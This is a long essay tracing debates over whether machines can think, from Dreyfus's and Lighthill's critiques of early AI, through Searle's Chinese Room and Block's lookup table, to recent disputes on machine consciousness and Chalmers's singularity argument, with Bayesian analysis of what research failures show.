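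Simon and his colleague Allen Newell headed an AI programme at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Brey (2001) relates that RAND recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the programme. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the researchers' claims with their record and concluded that they had no good grounds for their confidence.

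### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Dreyfus found the same pattern in chess, problem solving and translation: early success on simple tasks, then bold forecasts, then a slowdown. In 1958 Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw announced a program that played chess. Two years later a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. A geometry program proved the elementary theorem that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and another leading researcher praised it for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the proof went back to Pappus, in about AD 300. Five American government agencies had spent some $16 million on machine translation in ten years, but programs still could not use context to choose the right word.

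Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the field's first anthology, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, called this the fallacy of the first step. He had noticed that translation researchers solved many problems quickly, but that these were the simplest ones. People tend to solve the simplest problems first whether or not the hard ones have a solution. Early success is therefore almost as likely when the final goal is out of reach as when it is achievable, so by Bayes' rule it is weak evidence that the goal can be achieved.

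A first step is much better evidence when the same method keeps working as the task gets harder. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, lasted 12 seconds, and by October 1905 they could stay up for 39 minutes in an improved version of the same machine. Dreyfus complained that AI's methods had stopped working as the tasks got harder. In nine years, he wrote, chess programs had advanced only from playing badly on a six-by-six board to playing badly on a full one.

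Feigenbaum and Feldman also tried to put the burden of proof on the sceptics. They wrote that nobody had produced evidence, an argument or a theorem to show that machines could not reach human intelligence. But the lack of a proof of impossibility is no reason to expect success, just as it is no reason to expect a bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland. At this stage Dreyfus did not claim to have such a proof. He wrote that researchers had given no valid argument for expecting continued progress, and that nobody had given an argument against it either.

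### The assumptions behind the optimism

If the results were so poor, the optimism needed another source. Dreyfus traced it to the belief that all thinking consists of simple, separate operations like those of a digital computer. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, divided this belief into four assumptions:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with nerve cells as its on/off switches.
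- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to separate pieces of information.
- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can capture all intelligent behaviour, whether or not people follow such rules themselves.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, which a programmer could list for a machine.

Dreyfus thought that physiology had already undermined the idea that nerve cells are only switches. Nerve cells add up incoming signals in continuous amounts before they fire.

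Dreyfus objected to the second on methodological grounds. Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while they solved logic problems, and compared what they said with the steps of a program called the General Problem Solver. One comparison produced five mismatches, including one in which a person went back to correct an earlier step, which the program could not do. Newell and Simon supposed that the person had a more elaborate version of the same search procedure. Dreyfus pointed out that they had assumed people think this way in order to explain the mismatches, and later cited their programs as evidence for it. He also argued that a computer's ability to calculate a process in steps does not show that the process itself happens in steps. A planet, for example, does not solve the equations that astronomers use to predict its orbit.

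These criticisms show only that the assumptions lacked support. Dreyfus acknowledged in 1965 that a digital computer might still do what people do by other means. He also granted that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, but dismissed this as impractical because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. His criticism was of digital computers, and in the book he added that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours, with sense organs and a body, would no doubt be intelligent.

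In the last part of the 1965 paper, however, Dreyfus claimed that digital computers face a definite boundary, "near or far off", and so took on a burden of proof himself. He argued partly from the example of betting on horses. A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past results, but almost anything might turn out to matter, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A machine that checked every possibly relevant fact would never finish, while one that ignored some facts from the start would sometimes miss the decisive one. Dreyfus thought people escape this dilemma through "fringe consciousness", a dim awareness of many things they never examine. He concluded that building intelligent machines would need an entirely different kind of computer, and that for the present researchers could do "nothing directly" towards it.

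### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, answered with a long memo in 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. Papert charged that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none would. The charge fits the argument about horses, which assumes that a machine can take account of a fact only by examining it separately. In 1965 nobody could describe a program that did otherwise, but that did not show that such a program was impossible. The reply is much weaker against Dreyfus's account of the field's results, because pointing out that an algorithm might exist does not produce one.

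Papert also thought Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess was muddled. By then Dreyfus had himself lost a chess game, in 1967, to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. An AI newsletter joked that the program could beat Dreyfus even though a ten-year-old could beat it.

By playing at amateur level, Mac Hack refuted Dreyfus's 1965 statement that no program could play even amateur chess, and it weakened his suggestion that programs were already close to their limit. But the game did not support Simon's forecast, which required a world champion by that same year. One amateur game also could not test Dreyfus's stronger claim that chess programs guided by rules of thumb would run into a limit in principle. He argued that to define a notion such as "danger", a programmer would have to take in more and more of the position, and would end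 up defining danger in terms of itself. The real test came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, showing that Dreyfus was wrong about the limit and that Simon's date was thirty years too early. However, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so its victory was not evidence that people play chess by rapid searching.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

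The British dispute began when the Science Research Council, which funded most university science in Britain, had to decide which AI projects to support. Quarrels had also broken out in the AI department at Edinburgh, one of the largest in the country. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics, to survey the field. Lighthill described his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. The council published it in 1973 with comments by four other scientists, in a volume known as the *Lighthill Report*.

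Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, and category C was the study of the brain and nervous system, including computer models of it. He approved of both in principle. Category B was building robots, which he thought worthwhile only as a bridge between the other two and judged a failure. The encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report* summarises his forecast that within 25 years A would become ordinary engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B.

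His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. Suppose that a robot can choose among ten actions at each step and has to find a sequence that reaches its goal. If its computer checks a million sequences a second, the search takes the following times:

| Steps in the plan | Possible sequences | Time to check them all |
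|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^5 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours |
| 15 | 10^15 | 32 years |
| 20 | 10^20 | 3.2 million years |

Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a thousand times faster can plan only three more steps in the same time. A method that works well on a five-step toy problem may therefore be useless in a real kitchen or factory. This gives a mathematical reason for the pattern Dreyfus had described.

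John McCarthy, a founder of the field who worked at Stanford, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and used the word "heuristic" mainly for devices that reduce it. In the example, a rule of thumb that discards seven of the ten actions at each step leaves 3^20 sequences of twenty steps, or about 3.5 billion, which the same computer can check in an hour. But the rule may discard an action the solution needs. If only one sequence works, and the rule keeps the right action 95% of the time at each step, the solution survives all twenty steps only 36% of the time. Planning can still work despite the explosion, but only with very good heuristics, and in 1973 nobody knew whether people could find them for ordinary tasks.

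McCarthy's other main objection was that Lighthill's categories left out the central purpose of AI, which was to study problem solving independently of who or what does it. He also resisted the demand for results by a deadline. Lighthill was disappointed that chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur. McCarthy said that he would lose a £250 bet if they did no better by 1978, but that he could not see how to set a date by which the field had to reach master-level chess. He lost the bet when the other party, the Scottish master David Levy, beat the strongest program that year. McCarthy conceded that too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published forecasts that failed. He rated the field as "only moderately successful".

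The council cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh. The American defence research agency, the field's largest sponsor, also reduced its funding around 1974, partly because of Lighthill's report and partly because Congress had been pressing it to fund work of direct military use.

### How much failure counts against possibility

Lighthill's disappointment and McCarthy's refusal to name a date don't establish how far a sensible person should have lowered their confidence. A reader's comment under the blog post *AI prediction case study 2* observes that "never" is testable but "ever" is not. One working machine refutes the claim that machines will never do something, but no number of failures refutes the claim that one eventually will. Failures can still lower the probability of that second claim, and Bayes' rule shows by how much.

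Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that people can build a certain machine, and that if they can, the work so far had a 30% chance of producing it. Nobody has produced it. The prior probability that the machine was possible but would not have been built by now was 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the prior probability that it was impossible was 0.2. After years of failure, the probability that the machine is possible therefore falls from 80% to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.2), or about 74%.

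The result depends heavily on the 30%:

| Chance of success by now, if possible | Probability that it is possible, after failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 99% | 4% |

A sceptic in 1973 would have had trouble defending a figure near the bottom of the table. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the mid-1950s, had 73,728 bits of memory, but Turing had guessed that the imitation game might need a billion. If he was even roughly right, the early teams were very unlikely to succeed, so their failure was almost no evidence that strong AI is unachievable.

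Simon was in a worse position, because he had said that success was near. Someone who shared his confidence, and put the chance of success at 90% if the machine was possible, would have to lower the probability that it was possible from 80% to 29% after a failure, or else admit that the 90% was a mistake. A more realistic forecaster would be unsure from the start how hard the problem is, and might give 20% to "impossible", 40% to "possible and easy", with a 90% chance of success in the first period of work, and 40% to "possible and hard", with a 5% chance. After a failure, "easy" falls from 40% to 6%, while "hard" rises to 61% and "impossible" to 32%. The probability that the machine is possible falls only from 80% to 68%, but the chance of success in the next period, if the odds within each case stay the same, falls from 38% to 9%.

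Failure to produce results is thus much stronger evidence against a forecast of success than against the possibility of success. A research council mainly needs the forecast, because it has to decide whether its next grant would do more good elsewhere. Lighthill could have been right to advise the council against funding robot research and still have shown very little about whether anyone could ever build a thinking robot.

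### What Dreyfus got right

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, called Dreyfus's predictions of 1965 "astoundingly prescient". He foresaw that the optimism of the time would fade and that good chess programs were a long way off, because he understood how much trouble ambiguity and context would give computers. They thought he went wrong by pushing his conclusions to extremes and failing to foresee that researchers would invent new methods. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages intelligibly and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay.

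Armstrong and colleagues add that people in 1965 had good reasons to doubt Dreyfus, an outsider who contradicted the field's experts without having trained in it. They still think computer scientists should have accepted that he might be right and watched whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued, which would have taken very little effort. His success is a poor reason to trust outsiders in general, though, because people remember the critics who turned out to have a point and forget the rest.

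Dreyfus was right about symbolic programs, in which programmers write down the facts and rules. Such programs never handled ordinary language or ordinary scenes well. Systems that learn from examples later did. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside them, after which many weak cues affect each answer at once, and nobody has to list which facts are relevant. This resembles Dreyfus's fringe consciousness much more than the General Problem Solver. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother contrast the school of AI that relied on logic and problem solving with the one that relied on statistics and learning. Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017) write in *Toward the Starting Line* that Dreyfus met with hostility while the first school was dominant, and that the second received him more warmly.

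Chess also supports Dreyfus's argument that a good player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board and only then counts out the moves. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a trained network to pick out promising moves and a search to check them. It beat a leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second.

But AlphaZero runs on digital hardware, and so do the language models that now translate, solve riddles and read untidy handwriting. In 1965 Dreyfus put riddles, translation and the recognition of distorted patterns among the activities that no digital computer could take over. He argued only about rules that somebody writes down, but drew a conclusion about every program that a digital computer could run. He came close to seeing this gap when he granted that a digital machine could simulate a different kind of device. He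 dismissed the idea because the chemistry of a brain would take too long to calculate, but a far simpler network turned out to be enough for these tasks.

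## Searle's Chinese Room, 1980 onwards

Dreyfus had argued about what digital computers could do. John Searle, his colleague at Berkeley, argued that even a computer that could answer questions as well as any person would have no mind. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) took its example from a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale. The program could read a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, and answer that he had not eaten it, although the story did not say so. It relied on a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some supporters of AI concluded that the machine literally understood the story and that the program explained how people understand stories.

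### The room and the argument behind it

Searle knew no Chinese, and he imagined himself locked in a room where the following happens:

1. People outside pass in a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch, with rules in English for matching the symbols of one to the symbols of the other. He can recognise the symbols only by their shapes.
2. They pass in a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
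3. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers.
4. The programmers become so good at writing rules, and he becomes so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

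To people outside the room, Searle's answers in Chinese are as good as his answers in English, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that no computer understands Chinese merely by running the program.

Others had told similar stories before Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 Soviet story in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

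Searle later set out the reasoning as a short proof, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "derivation from axioms":

- Programs are purely formal, or syntactic: they specify what to do with symbols according to their shapes.
- Minds have contents, or semantics: a belief that it is raining is about rain.
- Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.
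- Therefore, programs by themselves are not sufficient for minds.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Few people dispute that programs are formal, since the same program can run on silicon chips, water pipes or, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed, a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Not many people dispute that beliefs are about things, either. The argument therefore depends on the premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics, and the Chinese Room is the evidence for that premise.

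In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked that premise with a parallel story about light. A man in a dark room waves a bar magnet up and down. This produces electromagnetic waves, and light consists of electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. A Victorian critic might have concluded that such waves could never be sufficient for light. But a magnet waved once a second produces waves about 300,000 kilometres long, while visible light has a wavelength of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical effects that explain light, whereas symbols as such can only bring about the next step of the program. The Churchlands' story shows that someone can fail to find a thing in a single odd case and draw the wrong conclusion about what it consists of, though it does not show that symbols can produce meaning.

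### The systems, robot and brain simulator replies

Searle presented his example at several universities before he published it, and in the paper he answered the objections he had heard. According to the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

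This answer assumes that a part of a person cannot understand what the person does not. A similar assumption fails for computers. A laptop can simulate an old games console, and the simulated console can crash while the laptop keeps running, although everything in the console is also in the laptop. In a 1984 thought experiment retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole imagined that each nerve cell in his brain was conscious. If the cells thought only in Chinese, they could still together produce a man who understood English and no Chinese, even if the idea seemed absurd to them.

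Searle has a better point when he asks what reason there is to say that the system understands. If the only reason is that the program answers questions correctly, the systems reply assumes that this is enough for understanding, which Searle denies. The exchange therefore leaves both sides with a burden of proof. To block Searle's proof, a critic needs to show only that the system might understand Chinese. But a supporter of strong AI in Searle's sense claims that it does, and the systems reply offers no evidence for that.

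In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle says this concedes that thinking is more than handling symbols, because it adds causal connections with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

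Searle is right about the concession, and it counts against the claim that the right program is sufficient for a mind. His reply that puts the man inside the robot is weaker, because the man is again only one part of the system. The robot's symbol for "hamburger" regularly appears when a hamburger is in front of the camera, and that connection may be part of what gives the symbol meaning. Someone who thinks so can accept every premise of Searle's proof and still believe that a computer with senses and limbs could have a mind.

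The brain simulator reply proposes a program that copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Its supporters argue that anyone who denies that this program understands Chinese must also deny that the speaker does. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each junction between nerve cells, so that Chinese answers come out. He finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together should understand anything, and says that they copy only the pattern of the firings, not the brain's power to cause mental states.

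Searle's water-pipe argument is the least persuasive of his answers. In 1714 the German philosopher Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, and said that a visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would likewise see only nerve cells squirting chemicals at each other, yet brains do think. Since nobody would see understanding among the pipes whether it was there or not, failing to see it is almost no evidence that it is absent. That leaves Searle's belief that the mind depends on the brain's physical and chemical properties. He had no evidence about which properties those were, and his opponents had no evidence that the pattern of nerve-cell firings was enough to produce a mind.

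Some critics combined all three replies by imagining a robot with a simulated brain and perfectly human behaviour. Searle agrees that people would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit such a robot with a mind if they knew nothing more about it, but he thinks they should stop doing so once they learn that a formal program produced the behaviour. He thus accepts that behaviour creates a presumption in the machine's favour, but holds that the program defeats that presumption. This follows only if his main argument is sound.

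### What the argument leaves open

Searle asks in the paper whether a machine could think and answers "obviously, yes", because people are machines of that kind. He is nevertheless often taken to have argued that no machine could think. He says that an artefact with nerve cells sufficiently like ours could think too, and perhaps one that used a different chemistry. When critics told him that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal powers the brain has, he had no objection, except that this would mean abandoning AI's precise and interesting claim that thinking is computation.

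Searle gives no reason to expect machines to perform badly. A business could use the room to serve its Chinese customers without receiving complaints. His argument therefore applies only to strong AI in his sense of the term, and people who cite it against AGI attribute to him a claim he did not make.

For the same reason, better machines cannot refute Searle's argument. He wrote that it did not depend on the details of Schank's program, and it applies without change to today's language models. In 1980 he imagined a program that could pass Turing's test, which was far beyond the technology of the time. Language models have since passed the test in short conversations, but the dispute about minds has not changed.

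### Intuition pumps and the lookup table

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who commented on the paper when it appeared, called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a story that produces a strong feeling about a case in place of an argument. He accepted some such stories, but objected that this one focuses attention on the easily pictured man instead of the program, which nobody can picture. In 1981, Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recommended that readers change the details of a thought experiment one at a time and see whether the feeling persists.

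Someone who pictures Searle leafing through a rulebook is imagining far less computation than a modern program does. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed Turing's test, needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word it produces, or about 8 × 10^11 operations. A man doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 26,000 years to produce a single word.

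Dennett's charge does not refute Searle, whose claim covers programs of any size and who could fairly ask why more rules should add meaning when a few add none. But it makes the feeling that nothing in the room understands Chinese much weaker evidence, because nobody has experience of such a system to base the feeling on. If readers set that feeling aside, as Norton's treatment of thought experiments as arguments would require, the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics needs other support.

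In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used an imagined machine to argue that good conversation does not guarantee intelligence. Its programmers write down in advance every sensible conversation of a certain length. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but Block thought that all the intelligence it showed belonged to the programmers.

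Suppose the conversations use thirty characters (the letters, a space and a few punctuation marks) and are only 500 characters long, or about ninety words. There are 30^500, or about 10^738, strings of that length. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a table that stored one string on each atom would have room for only one string in 10^658. The table would still be too large if it left out the nonsense. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each letter of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, which implies something like 2^500, or 10^150, sensible strings. That is 10^70 times the number of atoms.

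Block's lookup table is logically possible, which is enough to show that passing the Turing test is not by definition the same as being intelligent. But it is physically infeasible, so a real machine that converses well is not one. LLaMa-3.1-405B fits on a single hard disk, so it must compute its replies by a method that needs far less storage. Whether that method amounts to thinking is a separate question, but the lookup table gives no reason to suspect that it doesn't.

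### Simulated sugar and simulated sums

Searle also argued that a simulation of a mind is not a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm is not wet. He wrote that nobody would expect to get milk or sugar by running a computer simulation of lactation or photosynthesis. Massimo Pigliucci used the photosynthesis example in a 2010 video discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. The blogger Disagreeable Me has published an edited transcript of the passage. Pigliucci said that scientists understand photosynthesis very well and can simulate its chemical reactions, but that the simulation will never produce sugar because the process depends on particular chemicals. He thought that consciousness probably depends on the biology of the brain in the same way.

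Yudkowsky replied that thinking is more like arithmetic. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator and adds 2 and 2 gets 4, and this 4 is as good as the one from a real calculator.

Each man could accuse the other of assuming what he had to prove. The comparison with sugar supports Pigliucci only if consciousness is a physical product or depends on particular materials, which Yudkowsky denied. Pigliucci in turn denied that consciousness is a matter of processing information, and the comparison with sums supports Yudkowsky only if it is. Both analogies explain a position clearly, but neither is evidence for it. Arithmetic is the better model for ability, since a simulated chess player makes real moves and wins games, but it is much less clearly a good model for consciousness. Searle did not accept it even for understanding arithmetic, because a computer may print "4" but, he said, has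 no idea that "4" means 4.

Disagreeable Me argues for Yudkowsky's side without relying on an analogy. If the laws of physics are computable, a computer could in principle do all the brain's information processing and produce the same behaviour. If that behaviour was possible without consciousness, consciousness did not need to evolve. Since it did evolve, it probably comes with the processing. A reader objected that consciousness might be a side effect of the way evolution happened to build clever brains. The red colour of blood is a side effect of this kind. It comes from the iron compound that carries oxygen, but some artificial blood substitutes carry oxygen and are milky white. Disagreeable Me thinks something as remarkable as consciousness is unlikely to be a side effect, but claims only that his conclusion is probable.

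### Who has to prove that a machine is conscious

The question became practical when people began talking to language models every day. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, published a document calling Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang responded in *The Atlantic* in June with *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*. He starts with a request for a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan. A language model will write one, and nobody will think that it has brought either man back to life. If the model is asked for a conversation between a helpful chatbot and a user, Chiang argues, the chatbot is just as fictional, and it remains so when a real person types the user's lines.

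In a passage quoted in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), Chiang says being open to the idea that language models are conscious is like being open to the idea that Microsoft Word is. In his view, nobody has to consider whether closing a document ends somebody's existence, even if a philosopher points out that consciousness is poorly understood. He in effect places the burden of proof on anyone who says these systems are conscious, and holds that the idea does not deserve people's time until they meet it.

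It is reasonable to expect people who claim that a text generator has feelings to make their case first. The claim is surprising, and the generator's fluent talk about feelings is weak evidence for it, because a program trained on human writing would talk that way whether or not it had any. But Chiang goes further and says that language models are definitely not conscious. That claim also needs evidence, and his examples do not supply enough. The story about Caesar shows that a character in a text need not exist, but not that whatever produces the text has no experiences, since novelists invent characters and are conscious. The comparison with Word applies to the saved transcript, but not to the computation a model carries out when it writes.

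Several replies make a similar complaint. In Slow Boring's *Nobody knows what they’re talking about on A.I. consciousness*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias compares the question to whether a duck is a dinosaur. He argues that facts about ducks cannot settle it without an account of what a dinosaur is, and that Chiang has no account of what consciousness is. Shevlin (2026), in *Contra Chiang on Machine Consciousness*, says that people who think they understand AI consciousness do not.

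According to Berenson, in *On the myth of AI consciousness*, Chiang's first requirement for being persuaded that a program is conscious is that it have sense organs and a physical or virtual body. He believes that consciousness needs desires and emotions, and that these need a body. Searle, in his answer to the robot reply, held that sense organs and limbs would add nothing. The two prominent sceptics therefore disagree about whether giving a machine sense organs and a body would be evidence of a mind.

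Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, sides with Chiang. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, Harnad (2026) asks what anyone could offer beyond a negative argument without first explaining how and why anything feels. He says his own confidence that language models do not feel comes from empathy, not argument. But he points out that, until now, humans had never met anything that could hold a conversation except other humans, so evolution gave them no protection against being fooled. If so, empathy is working outside the conditions it evolved for, and a lack of empathy for a machine is hard to interpret.

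The philosopher Tom McClelland (2024) thinks that neither side can meet its burden of proof. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, he starts from the principle that people should attribute consciousness to AI, or deny it, only on scientific evidence. He is agnostic about a future machine that works on the same principles as current systems and has every feature that would count as strong evidence of consciousness in an animal. He does not extend this agnosticism to current systems, because he finds the doubts about them well founded.

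He illustrates the difficulty with global workspace theory, according to which a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its processes at once. Experiments on people support the theory. For example, people watching basketball players often fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit, which the theory explains as the gorilla failing to reach the workspace. If engineers built a machine with a global workspace, broadcasting might be enough to make it conscious, or broadcasting might produce consciousness only in living things. The experiments would have had the same results either way, because all the subjects were alive. McClelland calls this limit an "epistemic wall", and says that people on both sides get past it by a leap of faith. Those who expect conscious machines assume that the right computation is sufficient, while those who deny that machines can be conscious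 assume that biology is necessary. The neuroscientist Anil Seth's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) takes a view close to the second, that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. McClelland quotes Pigliucci as "entirely agnostic" on the matter, which is more cautious than Pigliucci's sugar example suggests.

One objection is that the same reasoning would rule out saying that chimpanzees are conscious, since nobody can explain why a chimpanzee's brain produces experience either. McClelland replies that evidence from humans extends to other organisms but not to machines. The neuroscientist Megan Peters, whom he cites, sees a difference of degree, with the prior probability of consciousness falling as a creature becomes less like a human. If she is right, human-like features in a machine are still some evidence of consciousness, and enough of them could make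 up for a low prior. If McClelland is right, those features have a likelihood ratio of 1, so no number of them would raise the probability that the machine is conscious.

A ratio of 1 also leaves every prior unchanged, so agnosticism requires the further claim that nobody has good grounds for starting with a high or low prior. McClelland accepts this and says that the evidence warrants no level of confidence in either direction. That makes the usual rule for precautions hard to apply, because an agnostic has no probability to put into it. He suggests that people deciding how to treat such machines should ask instead about sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. He thinks they can learn enough about sentience to guide their decisions.

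## Brains and evolution as evidence in Chalmers's argument, 2009–2012

In 2009 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a talk in New York about the singularity, a predicted runaway process in which machines more intelligent than people design even more intelligent ones. Massimo Pigliucci, who was in the audience, was unpersuaded and complained that Chalmers had simply stated his premises and said there was no reason to doubt them. Pigliucci argued that anyone who makes a novel claim has to give positive reasons to think it may be true, and that nobody else has to prove it false.

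Pigliucci also objected to the words "absent defeaters", which Chalmers had attached to every premise and to the conclusion. According to Pigliucci, Chalmers told a questioner that a defeater was more or less anything people or nature could put in the way of AI. Pigliucci thought this reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless something else proves it false.

### The published argument

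Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in full. It starts from the claim that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, and goes on from there to superintelligence. Only the starting claim bears on whether people can build strong AI in the common sense of the term. Chalmers supports it with two arguments, one from the brain and one from evolution. He calls the first the emulation argument:

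- The human brain is a machine.
- People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If they emulate it, there will be AI.
- Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. By "before long" he means within centuries. He measures intelligence entirely by behaviour here, so Searle could accept the conclusion and still deny that the emulation has a mind.

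The premises of the evolutionary argument are that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and that if evolution could do this, people can produce AI before long. Chalmers expects people to be much faster than evolution because they can plan, while evolution works without foresight.

Chalmers's article answers Pigliucci's main complaint by giving positive reasons to think strong AI is achievable, although the reasons are not equally good. Biology strongly supports the premise that the brain is a machine, since every other organ appears to be one. The premise that people will be able to emulate the brain within centuries rests mostly on the general progress of science, and Chalmers admits that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

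Chalmers also defines "defeater" narrowly, as anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, and others are motivational, such as a lack of interest or a ban. Babbage's calculating engine illustrates an unused capacity, because Victorian workshops could have built it but nobody paid for it. Chalmers points out that if "defeater" covered anything that could prevent the outcome, his conclusion would be nearly trivial. Under his narrower definition, the argument can fail. If the brain depended on a process that nobody could ever copy, people would lack the capacity to create such systems, and the prediction would fail without any defeater.

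The definition still doesn't settle whether a prohibitive computing cost would refute the argument or count as a defeater. If emulating a brain turned out to need more computing power than anyone could ever afford, a critic would say that people lack the capacity, which refutes the argument. A supporter could call the same fact a shortage of resources, which the condition "absent defeaters" allows for. Chalmers expects energy and money to be sufficient, but anyone testing his conclusion needs to know in advance which reading applies.

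Chalmers's view of the burden of proof is closer to Pigliucci's than one might expect from their quarrel. He says that opponents of the singularity should make clear where they think the case for it fails, and that proponents should argue that no obstacle or defeater will intervene.

### The commentators and the bill for emulation

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the article. Awret's *Introduction* to them (2012) lists the premises the critics rejected. Chalmers responded in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He counted about seven wholehearted sceptics and thought only three of them had engaged with his arguments in detail.

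The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that nerve cells constantly adapt, so they are not fixed components that can be copied. Chalmers answered that a simulation can include the chemistry by which they adapt. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that a brain cannot be separated from its surroundings. Chalmers answered that engineers can put the AI in a robot or simulate the surroundings too. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers replied that a copy is good enough if it differs from the original by no more than the brain's ordinary random fluctuations. Turing had made a similar point about digital computers that imitate machines with continuously moving parts.

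The AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought that designing a machine more intelligent than people would require complete knowledge of how our own minds work. Chalmers answered that emulating a brain might produce human-level intelligence by brute force, without that knowledge, and that people could then learn how the emulation works by experimenting on it.

All these replies are reasonable as claims about possibility, but most of them add to what people must simulate: the chemistry of adaptation, then a body, then an environment. Chalmers allows more time for these additions. He thinks it more than likely that by 2100 people will simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He adds another century for any remaining structure that matters, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He calls these estimates "seat-of-the-pants" and says they are not science.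 Because a schedule of three centuries is hard to refute, it gives an engineer or a research council very little information.

### What the brain proves

The human brain is an existence proof that about a litre and a half of ordinary matter, running on roughly 20 watts, can have human-level intelligence, so such intelligence does not require a huge machine. The only way to reject this proof is to claim that human intelligence depends partly on something non-physical. Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way that people could not emulate, though he doesn't consider the matter settled.

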